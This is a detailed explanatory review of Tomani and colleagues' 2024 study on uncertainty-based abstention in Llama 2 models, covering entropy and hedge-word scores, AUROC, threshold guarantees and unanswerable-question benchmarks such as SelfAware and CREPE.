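# Uncertainty-based abstention in language models: the study by Tomani and colleagues (2024)

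## How the study scores uncertainty and decides when to abstain

Uncertainty-based abstention is a way to make a question-answering system more reliable by withholding its most doubtful answers. A program computes an uncertainty score for each answer, and if the score is above a set threshold, the user sees a message that the system cannot answer. Engineers have used this technique for decades in programs that sort inputs into categories. It is harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a free-text answer has no single obvious measure of uncertainty.

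In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024), Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues at Meta and the Technical University of Munich tested whether any of four uncertainty measures could identify wrong answers, questions with no correct answer, and unsafe answers. Three of the measures use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output, and the fourth counts hedge words such as "perhaps". They reported that the right measure raised accuracy by 2% to 8%, caught about half of the unanswerable questions and filtered out 70% to 99% of unsafe responses, all "with almost no additional computational overhead". They tested only Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, so the figures describe only that generation.

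### The reject option

The borrowed idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described a recognition system by its error rate and its rejection rate, which trade off against each other, and derived the best rule for rejecting inputs. Under this rule, the classifier declines to decide when the probability of the most likely category is too low. The cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a withheld one, the classifier should decline whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) traces this approach, called the cost-based model, to Chow. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe rejection as a third decision that expresses doubt, and give tumour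 diagnosis as a case where it matters, because a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable diagnosis requires an expert.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Language models have a more fundamental problem, because the probability of a string of words is not the probability that the string is true. A correct sentence can have a low probability merely because there are many other ways to state the same fact. Researchers therefore can't calculate the threshold from the costs, as Chow could, and have to choose it using questions whose answers are already known. Tomani and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and plotted the results. Methods that set a threshold with a statistical guarantee come from other work.

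It is also far from obvious that one kind of score should cover all three situations. In their survey of abstention research, *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) separate three grounds for abstaining: nobody could answer the query, the model has low confidence in its response, or the query or response conflicts with human values. They give each ground its own function and warn that answerability and values are difficult to model as confidence. Tomani and colleagues try to model them that way, though they end up with different scores for different situations.

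### Token probabilities, base models and RLHF models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9, and all the other tokens would share the remaining 0.1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

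A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an RLHF model by collecting human judgements about which of several answers is better, then using reinforcement learning to reward the model for the kind of answer people prefer. Tomani and colleagues used Llama 2 in both forms, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, because its open release gives direct access to token probabilities.

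The extra training changes those probabilities a lot. Tomani and colleagues found that the RLHF models were more confident and varied less in their answers. On one set of questions that the models got wrong, the mean predictive entropy (a score explained below) was 10.34 for the base model and 4.63 for the RLHF model. A general fall like this doesn't make abstention worse as long as wrong answers still score higher than right ones, but a threshold chosen for one model won't work for the other.

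### Three scores from token probabilities

The procedure follows the same order for every uncertainty score. The model generates an answer, a program computes the score, and the system compares the score with the threshold to decide whether to show the answer or abstain. The procedure doesn't change the model, and abstaining saves no computation because the model has already generated the answer.

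Negative log-likelihood needs only the one answer that the user would see. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ of $L$ tokens,

$$NLL(x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x),$$

where $s_{<l}$ stands for the tokens that come before token $l$. A near-certain token adds almost nothing to the sum and a doubtful one adds a lot.

A drawback of this score is that every extra token raises it. In an invented example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.38 (in natural logarithms, as throughout), while an answer of forty tokens, each with probability 0.95, scores 2.05. The long answer is scored as more than five times as uncertain, although its tokens are more likely on average. A threshold of 1 would withhold the long answer and allow the short one.

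Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, to 0.13 for the short answer and 0.05 for the long one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction, called length normalisation, assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not. In their tests it had a large effect on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages with answers of mixed length, and no effect on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where the reference answers are a word or a short phrase. Tomani and colleagues do not include length normalisation in their formulas.

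A broader comparison suggests that negative log-likelihood works less well on longer answers. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) tested the probability of the whole answer, which ranks answers exactly as negative log-likelihood does. On a scale where 0 means withholding answers at random and 1 means withholding them in the best possible order, it scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on outputs of more than 210. The length bands mix different tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

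Predictive entropy draws on several answers. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: it is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. No one can list every answer a model might give, so Tomani and colleagues sample $N$ answers to the same question and average their negative log-likelihoods:

$$PE(x) \approx \frac{NLL_1 + NLL_2 + \dots + NLL_N}{N},$$

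where $NLL_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the $i$-th sampled answer.

Likely answers appear more often among the samples, so the plain average already gives them more weight. Answer length still affects the average because each term is a sum over tokens. Tomani and colleagues do not state $N$, the number of answers sampled per question. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten, as did Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) from the same Oxford group in their *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

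Predictive entropy rises even when answers differ only in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so a model that splits its probability between them gets a higher entropy even though both give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues devised semantic entropy to address this. A smaller model, DeBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another, compares the sampled answers in pairs, with the question attached to each for context. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other, and the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

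The grouping can be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method put them in separate groups, so it scored a consistent answer as uncertain.

### A problem in the semantic entropy formula

For $C$ groups of meaning with probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_C$, the formula that Tomani and colleagues give for semantic entropy amounts to

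$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{\log P_1 + \log P_2 + \dots + \log P_C}{C}.$$

This resembles the formula for predictive entropy, with groups in place of answers. But each group counts once, however many samples fall into it, so repeated answers no longer get extra weight.

Taken literally, the formula can score a nearly certain model as more uncertain than an evenly split one. In a made-up example, a model that puts 0.9 of its probability on one meaning and 0.1 on another scores 1.20, while a model that splits its probability evenly between two meanings scores 0.69. True entropy multiplies each term by its probability, $-\sum_j P_j \log P_j$, and gives 0.33 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, correctly ranking the evenly split model as more uncertain.

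The confusion goes back to Kuhn and colleagues. They define semantic entropy as the weighted sum, and their worked example, with 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London, comes to 0.33. They then estimate it with the unweighted average over groups and call that estimate unbiased. It would be unbiased if the average ran over the samples, counting a meaning each time it came up, but not if each distinct group counts only once. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by rescaling the group probabilities to sum to one and then weighting each term.

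The published averages suggest that Tomani and colleagues used the unweighted formula. For questions that the RLHF model answered wrongly, mean semantic entropy was 6.96 and mean predictive entropy was 4.63. Merging answers into groups can only lower entropy, so a true semantic entropy computed from the same samples and probabilities could not be the higher of the two. The rescaled version cannot exceed 2.30 with ten groups, and would need more than a thousand groups to reach 6.96. The unweighted formula can produce such values, but this is not proof, because another discrepancy in the scores remains unexplained. Predictive entropy is supposed to be an average of negative log-likelihoods, yet its mean was less than half the mean negative log-likelihood for the same questions, which was 11.2. Perhaps the sampled answers were shorter than the single answer, or the code normalised one score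 and not another.

The unweighted score may still be useful. It tends to rise with the number of distinct meanings, because each meaning tends to have less probability when there are more of them. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. But good results for the weighted score, such as those of Farquhar and colleagues, do not necessarily apply to the unweighted score that Tomani and colleagues printed.

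### Counting hedge words

In-dialogue uncertainty (InDU) is the number of hedge words in the answer, and it does not use probabilities. Tomani and colleagues did not prompt the model to express doubt because they wanted to see whether it would hedge without being asked.

Tomani and colleagues take their word list from *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (Islam, Xiao and Mercer, 2020). Islam and colleagues were studying tension between interviewer and interviewee in eight life-story interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide. The list has 76 entries, including "suppose", "seemingly", "unclear", "maybe" and "usually". The interviews are very different from chatbot prose, though the words on the list are fairly ordinary.

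Many hedge words have other uses. "Assume" is a hedge in "I assume they were responsible" but not in a sentence about people who assumed the role of parents. Islam and colleagues wrote grammatical rules to tell such cases apart, while Tomani and colleagues describe a plain count and mention no rules. Even the full detector, with its rules and extra lists of phrases, raised many false alarms. It found 88.3% of the sentences that most annotators considered hedged, but only 32.1% of the sentences it flagged were in that group. Hedged sentences made up only 247 of the 3,000 in that test, which lowers the second figure, so the rate for chatbot answers could be quite different. A noisy count can still separate two sets of answers well enough if the noise affects both about equally.

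Answer length again distorts the score. A 50-word answer with two hedges scores 2, while a 300-word answer that hedges half as often per word scores 6. A refusal that uses none of the listed words scores 0, even if it is a plain admission of ignorance.

### How to tell whether a score works

To compare the scores without settling on a threshold, Tomani and colleagues use AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. (Kuhn and colleagues state the definition with right and wrong answers swapped, evidently a slip.)

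For example, a model might give three right answers with uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and two wrong answers with scores of 0.9 and 2.0. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.9 against 1.1, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are withheld. With all five answers shown, accuracy is 60%. Withholding the most uncertain, a wrong answer with a score of 2.0, raises it to 75%. Withholding the next, a right answer at 1.1, is a false abstention and lowers accuracy to 67%. Withholding the wrong answer at 0.9 leaves two right answers, so accuracy reaches 100%, but three of the five questions go unanswered. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat.

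AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. The accuracy-rejection curve starts from the model's overall accuracy, so an accurate model can have a high curve even with a mediocre uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues note this sensitivity in their own version of the measure. For safety, Tomani and colleagues plot the share of safe responses instead of accuracy. For unanswerable questions, they plot the share detected against the share of false abstentions.

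### What each score costs

| Score | Answers generated per question | Second model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 1 | no | needed |
| Predictive entropy | N samples | no | needed |
| Semantic entropy | N samples | DeBERTa, to group answers | needed |
| InDU | 1 | no | not needed |

The claim of almost no additional overhead is fair for negative log-likelihood and InDU, but not for the sampling scores. The model already computes the token probabilities, so adding up their logarithms takes very little extra computation, and counting words takes even less. For the sampling scores, drawing ten samples in addition to the answer shown to the user means the model writes eleven answers instead of one.

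Most of the computation goes into sampling the answers, and comparing them with DeBERTa adds little. Ten answers make at most 45 pairs, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that comparing a pair takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. Vashurin and colleagues rate whole-answer probability as needing little computation and semantic entropy as needing a lot. For short answers, they recommend low-computation scores based on a single answer, which often do about as well.

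The claim of little extra computation therefore fits two of the three headline results, which use hedge words to detect unanswerable questions and negative log-likelihood to detect unsafe answers. The accuracy gain that Tomani and colleagues report on TriviaQA uses semantic entropy, which needs more computation. This is a little awkward, because they fault rival methods for their extra computation, including one that relies on three external models. A better defence of semantic entropy is that its benefits justify the computation. In a University of Oxford announcement of the *Nature* paper, its senior author, Yarin Gal, called the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

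A model offered only as an online service may return text without token probabilities, in which case InDU is the only one of the four scores that works as described. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4, so they built a "discrete" semantic entropy, which uses the share of samples in each group as the probability of that meaning. If nine out of ten samples name Paris, Paris gets a probability of 0.9. They found that this version performed about as well as the standard one. Because it doesn't use token probabilities, answer length no longer affects the score directly, but it still needs all the samples.

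## Withholding wrong answers to answerable questions

Tomani and colleagues first tested the uncertainty scores on questions that have a right answer, using the Llama 2 base and RLHF models and five datasets. The questions in TriviaQA and SciQA require recalling facts, which in SciQA are about scholarly research. CoQA has questions about a supplied passage. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning, and GSM8K has maths word problems for schoolchildren.

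### Grading the answers

Computing an AUROC requires labeling every answer right or wrong. Chat models rarely reply with the bare reference answer, so Tomani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They compared this rule with human judges on 200 answers from each of two datasets. The rule gave an accuracy of 85.0% on TriviaQA and 65.0% on SciQA, while the judges gave 87.5% and 77.0%.

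On SciQA, the rule marked 70 of the 200 answers wrong, but the judges must have accepted at least 24 of those, about a third. If the mislabelled answers are random, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and the scores separate right from wrong answers better than it suggests. But an oddly phrased answer has a low probability and is also more likely to miss the reference wording, so a score's AUROC could be inflated because the score detects odd phrasing. Tomani and colleagues report no such check against judges for the other three datasets. On GSM8K, the rule could instead mark wrong answers as right, because a worked solution contains many numbers and may include the right one before reaching a wrong result.

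Stricter matching is worse at recognizing right answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, that had been graded by exact matching. They judged that 40 of the responses marked wrong were right, and they overturned none of the 64 marked right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

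### How well the scores ranked right and wrong answers

These are the AUROCs for the RLHF models:

| Dataset | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | InDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
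| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy did best on the three factual datasets, which is the basis for recommending it. But GSM8K lowers its average, which is no higher than that of predictive entropy and only 0.02 above that of negative log-likelihood, a measure that needs just one answer. On the factual datasets, the extra sampling improved scores by 0.05 to 0.08. Gabriel and Wang (2026) found an even smaller benefit in factual question answering, where adding agreement between sampled answers to the model's confidence in its first token raised AUROC only marginally.

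Hedge words were nearly useless for identifying wrong answers, except on StrategyQA, where InDU tied for the best score, at a modest 0.64. On CoQA, right answers tended to contain slightly more hedging than wrong ones.

The GSM8K results are the most worrying, because a system that reasons in several steps has more chances to go wrong. Uncertainty measures may fail here because a model can write a false step as fluently as a true one, and in a long solution the probabilities mostly reflect how the model words each step. Semantic entropy, whose AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing, may also count two correct solutions as different meanings, because solutions that take different routes don't always imply each other.

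Maths answers can still carry a usable signal. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K problems, grading by the final number. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token, reached an AUROC of 0.72, but solution length alone reached 0.85. Withholding the longer half of the solutions left 96.0% accuracy on the rest, compared with 93.2% when withholding the half with higher token entropy. Length probably works because harder problems take longer to solve, so it is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, but any uncertainty score for maths should beat it.

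### What the gain on TriviaQA amounts to

The study's headline accuracy gain of 2% to 8% seems to come from two points on a single accuracy-rejection curve, for the RLHF model on TriviaQA with semantic entropy. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Tomani and colleagues describe the withheld answers as "only a few highly uncertain samples", which is hard to reconcile with withholding a quarter of all answers.

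For 1,000 questions, the model starts with 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones. Withholding 50 leaves 950, of which 817 are right, so the withheld answers include about 23 wrong and 27 right. Withholding 250 removes about 100 wrong answers and 150 right ones, and leaves about 55 wrong answers among the 750 shown. Withholding 250 at random would have removed only 39 wrong answers, so the score clearly helps identify them, although most of the withheld answers are right.

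Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, much as in Chow's rule. The first 50 abstentions prevent 23 errors, so they are worthwhile if showing a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as abstaining. The next 200 prevent about 78 more, which raises the threshold to about 2.6 times. Abstaining would easily be worthwhile in a system that passes withheld questions about drug doses to a pharmacist. It might not be in a quiz app that has nobody to pass them to, where users would see a refusal for one question in four.

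### Whether RLHF preserves the ranking

RLHF made Llama 2 more confident and its answers less varied, but Tomani and colleagues argue that uncertainty measures can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones. The average results support this, with semantic entropy scoring 0.68 at this ranking on the base models and 0.69 on the RLHF models. Some scores changed much more on individual datasets. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on CoQA, while that of negative log-likelihood rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

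Liu argues that tuning can destroy the signal altogether. If all the sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu sampled ten answers per question on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when grouped by overlap in wording, and for 79% when grouped by similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Among the 40%, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every score was the same, while token entropy still reached 0.60.

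The tuning appears to be responsible. In a subset of 200 questions, 1.0% gave a single group with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. But the effect varies widely between models. The rate was 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 model and 0.5% for Tulu 3, a Llama model with a different tuning recipe. In another family, where Liu could test each stage of training, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning.

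The larger figures are somewhat doubtful. A limit of 40 tokens per answer left little room for variety, and when Liu raised it to 200 on a sample of 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8%. The grouping method matters even more. Mistral-7B's answers formed a single group on 1% of questions when grouped by wording, and on 78% of a smaller sample when grouped by embeddings. A second embedding model gave 92%. Liu counts this as independent confirmation, which seems too strong because the two models' group counts per question were barely correlated (0.03).

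Grouping answers by mutual implication, the method closest to that of Kuhn and colleagues, produced a single group on at most 9% of questions, yet semantic entropy still scored no better than 0.51 overall. So uniform answers can't be the whole explanation. TruthfulQA is built around falsehoods that people often repeat, and a model may well repeat them in varied words, or vary its answers just as much when they are true.

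The collapse would also not fully apply to the Llama 2 study, because Tomani and colleagues' printed formula does not rescale the group probabilities. With one group, the formula gives the negative logarithm of that group's total probability, which still varies between questions. Predictive entropy averages token probabilities, so it also keeps some signal when all the answers agree.

### Answers that are confidently wrong

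Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same kind of failure on TriviaQA itself. They used the version of semantic entropy that counts samples, and its AUROC ranged from 0.75 on Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 on Llama 3.2 3B. On Qwen3 4B the AUROC was a respectable 0.84, yet the entropy was almost zero for a large share of the questions, including some the model answered wrongly.

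A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so the system shows all of them or none. If 15% of the answers with a score of zero are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below 15%, however good the ranking is elsewhere. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where thresholds on the entropy scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly everything. AUROC doesn't reveal this floor because it averages over all pairs of answers, while a strict system shows only the most certain ones.

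Their remedy is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. On Qwen3 4B the probe beat semantic entropy, 0.89 to 0.84, and the two together reached 0.91. Phillips and colleagues report that combining the signals generally helps, but adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of twelve pairings of model and dataset, and lowered it on every dataset for Llama and Ministral. The case for the probe is therefore strongest for models that are often confidently wrong, and a developer would first have to measure how often that happens.

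All four models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues warn that larger ones may fail differently. The other recent experiments in this area used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so how these scores behave on the leading commercial models is largely unknown.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Tomani and colleagues give no rule for choosing a threshold. One obvious rule is to pick the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate within a target on questions with known answers. Phillips and colleagues did this with 150 questions per dataset, but when the target was strict, the error rate on new questions was sometimes well above it. With so few questions, a threshold can meet the target by chance.

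Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a margin for luck. The operator chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and a tolerated chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score and a label. For a candidate threshold $t$, a program counts the answers it would show, $n(t)$, and the wrong ones among them, $w(t)$. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate:

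$$B(t) = \frac{w(t)}{n(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(t)}}.$$

The program selects the largest threshold with $B(t) \le \alpha$. If there is none, it reports that the target is unattainable.

In a made-up example, a threshold accepts 500 calibration answers, of which 30 (6%) are wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the upper bound on the error rate is 11.5% and the threshold misses a 10% target. With 2,000 answers and the same observed error rate, the bound drops to 8.7% and the threshold meets the target. Dong and Shinnou also offer the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a general inequality. It gives about 8% for the 500 answers, so the same threshold would meet the target.

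Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The proof accounts for this by fixing a list of $K$ thresholds in advance and using $\delta/K$ for each. In practice, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration data as a threshold and used the full $\delta$. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which goes through the thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their printed algorithm continues to the end and keeps the last threshold that passed, so the theorem does not cover it as written.

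The method mostly worked in practice. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 11.5% with nothing withheld. With a 5% target, the Clopper–Pearson version had an error rate of 4.2% on new questions and showed 72% of answers. The method worked less well for weaker models. For Qwen2.5-3B, it found no valid threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and in the other splits the model answered only 24% of questions on average.

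The guarantee covers only what the labels count as errors. Dong and Shinnou accept an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of TriviaQA wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested the same model on the same dataset with another language model as the judge. They measured a 22% error rate even after using semantic entropy to withhold 27% of the answers. Different prompts and question samples may explain some of the gap, but the most likely cause is Dong and Shinnou's lenient labelling, which a margin for luck does not correct.

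The proof also assumes exchangeability, which means here that the calibration questions and the users' questions come from the same source, with the same model and settings. Terven and colleagues show that a threshold set on one dataset can work badly on another. They calibrated Qwen3-14B's own confidence on TriviaQA and showed only answers with an estimated chance of at least 65% of being right. Of the answers shown, 23% were wrong on new TriviaQA questions and 63% were wrong on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Their method had no formal guarantee, but a guarantee that rests on exchangeability would not have applied to NQ-Open.

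### Training a model to abstain

The alternative to a threshold is to teach the model when to say "I don't know". TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. A model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer mistakes, so to compare a model trained this way with a threshold, Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold at which both systems answered the same share of questions.

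At equal answer rates, TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with an abstention threshold. Across three models and three datasets, 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. So the trained model was no better at choosing when to abstain. It made fewer errors because training had also taught it to answer more questions correctly.

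Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and applied a threshold afterwards. With a probe as the score, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy as the score, the two error rates were about equal. An operator can also change how often the model answers at any time by adjusting the threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its answer rate by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

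These experiments also qualify the claim that further training preserves the ranking. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, most of all on Llama 3.1 8B. The performance of a probe refitted to the trained model declined much less. The gain in accuracy usually outweighed the loss in signal quality.

Terven and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They kept Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a separate copy of it, with a small set of added weights, to judge whether an answer was correct. Compared with a threshold on the original model's confidence, this selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Their reinforcement-learning variants gave no consistent gain across three training runs each, but each run used only 504 questions,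 so this is weak evidence against the approach. On NQ-Open, the selector still beat the confidence threshold on average, but under a scoring rule that penalised errors, it did worse than a system that never answers.

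## Recognising questions that have no answer

A question such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" has no correct answer, so a model that names a colour must be making it up. Tomani and colleagues use "hallucination" only for made-up answers to unanswerable questions, though the word usually covers any invented falsehood. They again used Llama 2 to test whether the same four uncertainty scores could separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

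### The SelfAware questions

The questions come from SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

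In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of taste, 25 lacked a scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 required imagining the future and 10 had too many variables. None of these categories covers false premises, so the iPhone question is not typical of the dataset. "Are we alone in the universe?" is more typical, and a sensible reply would discuss it cautiously. One published example even looks answerable. If John has earned 24 dollars and spends "3 or 5" a week, his money will last either eight weeks or just under five.

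Tomani and colleagues labelled the questions, not the responses, so any response to an unanswerable question counts as a hallucination, even one explaining that nobody knows the answer. Their claim to avoid 50% of hallucinations therefore means that they detected about 50% of unanswerable questions. Counting hedges is also most likely to flag responses that already express doubt, and to miss the confident, made-up answers that would mislead users most.

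### Hedge words did better than probabilities

These are the AUROCs on SelfAware. The last two rows compare unanswerable questions only with answerable ones that the model got wrong.

| Unanswerable questions compared with | Model | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | InDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answerable questions | Base | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| All answerable questions | RLHF | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
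| Wrongly answered questions | Base | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Wrongly answered questions | RLHF | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

InDU, which was nearly useless for finding wrong answers, was the best score here. The entropy scores did a little better than chance in the first comparison, probably because the answerable questions include many that the model got right with confidence. Without those, the RLHF model's statistical scores all fell below 0.5. Its mean predictive entropy was 4.20 on unanswerable questions and 4.63 on wrongly answered ones, so it was slightly more certain when no answer existed. (Tomani and colleagues describe this difference as a slight increase, which their own numbers contradict.)

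The RLHF model used an average of 4.79 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.67 on answerable ones. The standard deviations were 4.45 and 2.3, so the two sets of counts overlap a lot. Some of the gap may also arise because open questions invite longer answers, and InDU does not correct for length.

Tomani and colleagues credit RLHF with making the number of hedge words a better signal that a question has no answer, but the average counts barely changed. The base model averaged 4.41 hedge words on unanswerable questions and 1.75 on questions it answered wrongly, compared with 4.79 and 1.92 after RLHF. The higher AUROC must come mostly from less overlap between the counts for the two kinds of question.

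### The value of catching half

At one threshold on the hedge count, the system withheld answers to about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones. How useful this is depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the system abstains on 50 of them and on 90 of the other 900, so 50 of its 140 abstentions (36%) are justified. If 500 are unanswerable, 250 of its 300 abstentions (83%) are justified.

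In SelfAware itself, 31% of the questions are unanswerable, and at that proportion about 69% of abstentions would be justified. Yin and colleagues chose the proportion to reflect real use but give no evidence that it does. An operator would have to measure the proportion among its own users' questions.

Reporting only the first of the two rates hides this problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to abstain, reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

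### How much the vocabulary gives away

The probabilities of newer models have the same weakness. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Wagner trained a small classifier on two measures of output confidence, the average log probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The classifier separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and larger models did no better. The same two measures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84.

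But the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware can be told apart partly by their wording, because they come from different sources and differ in subject and style. A classifier given only the words of each question, and no model output, scored 0.87. InDU, which counts hedges in the model's answers, scored 0.75 with Llama 2 on a different sample of the dataset, so a filter that never runs the language model might do better.

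This also makes it less clear what InDU detects. People writing about God, the future or personal taste tend to use words like "perhaps", and a model trained on their writing may do the same without detecting that the question is unanswerable. Other abstention tests have a similar flaw. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which covers questions about a robot's surroundings, models trained to abstain scored almost as well with the images removed, and a simple word-based classifier matched them.

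### False premises in ordinary questions

A fairer test uses questions from a single source. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from online forums and found that 25% contained a false presupposition. Wagner repeated the comparison with 500 of those with a false presupposition and 500 sound questions, all from the same Reddit forum. The ranges below cover the five models.

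| Signal | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Output confidence was close to useless on CREPE because the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. It does work for some unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 about invented countries, output confidence scored 0.90, apparently because unfamiliar names lowered the model's confidence.

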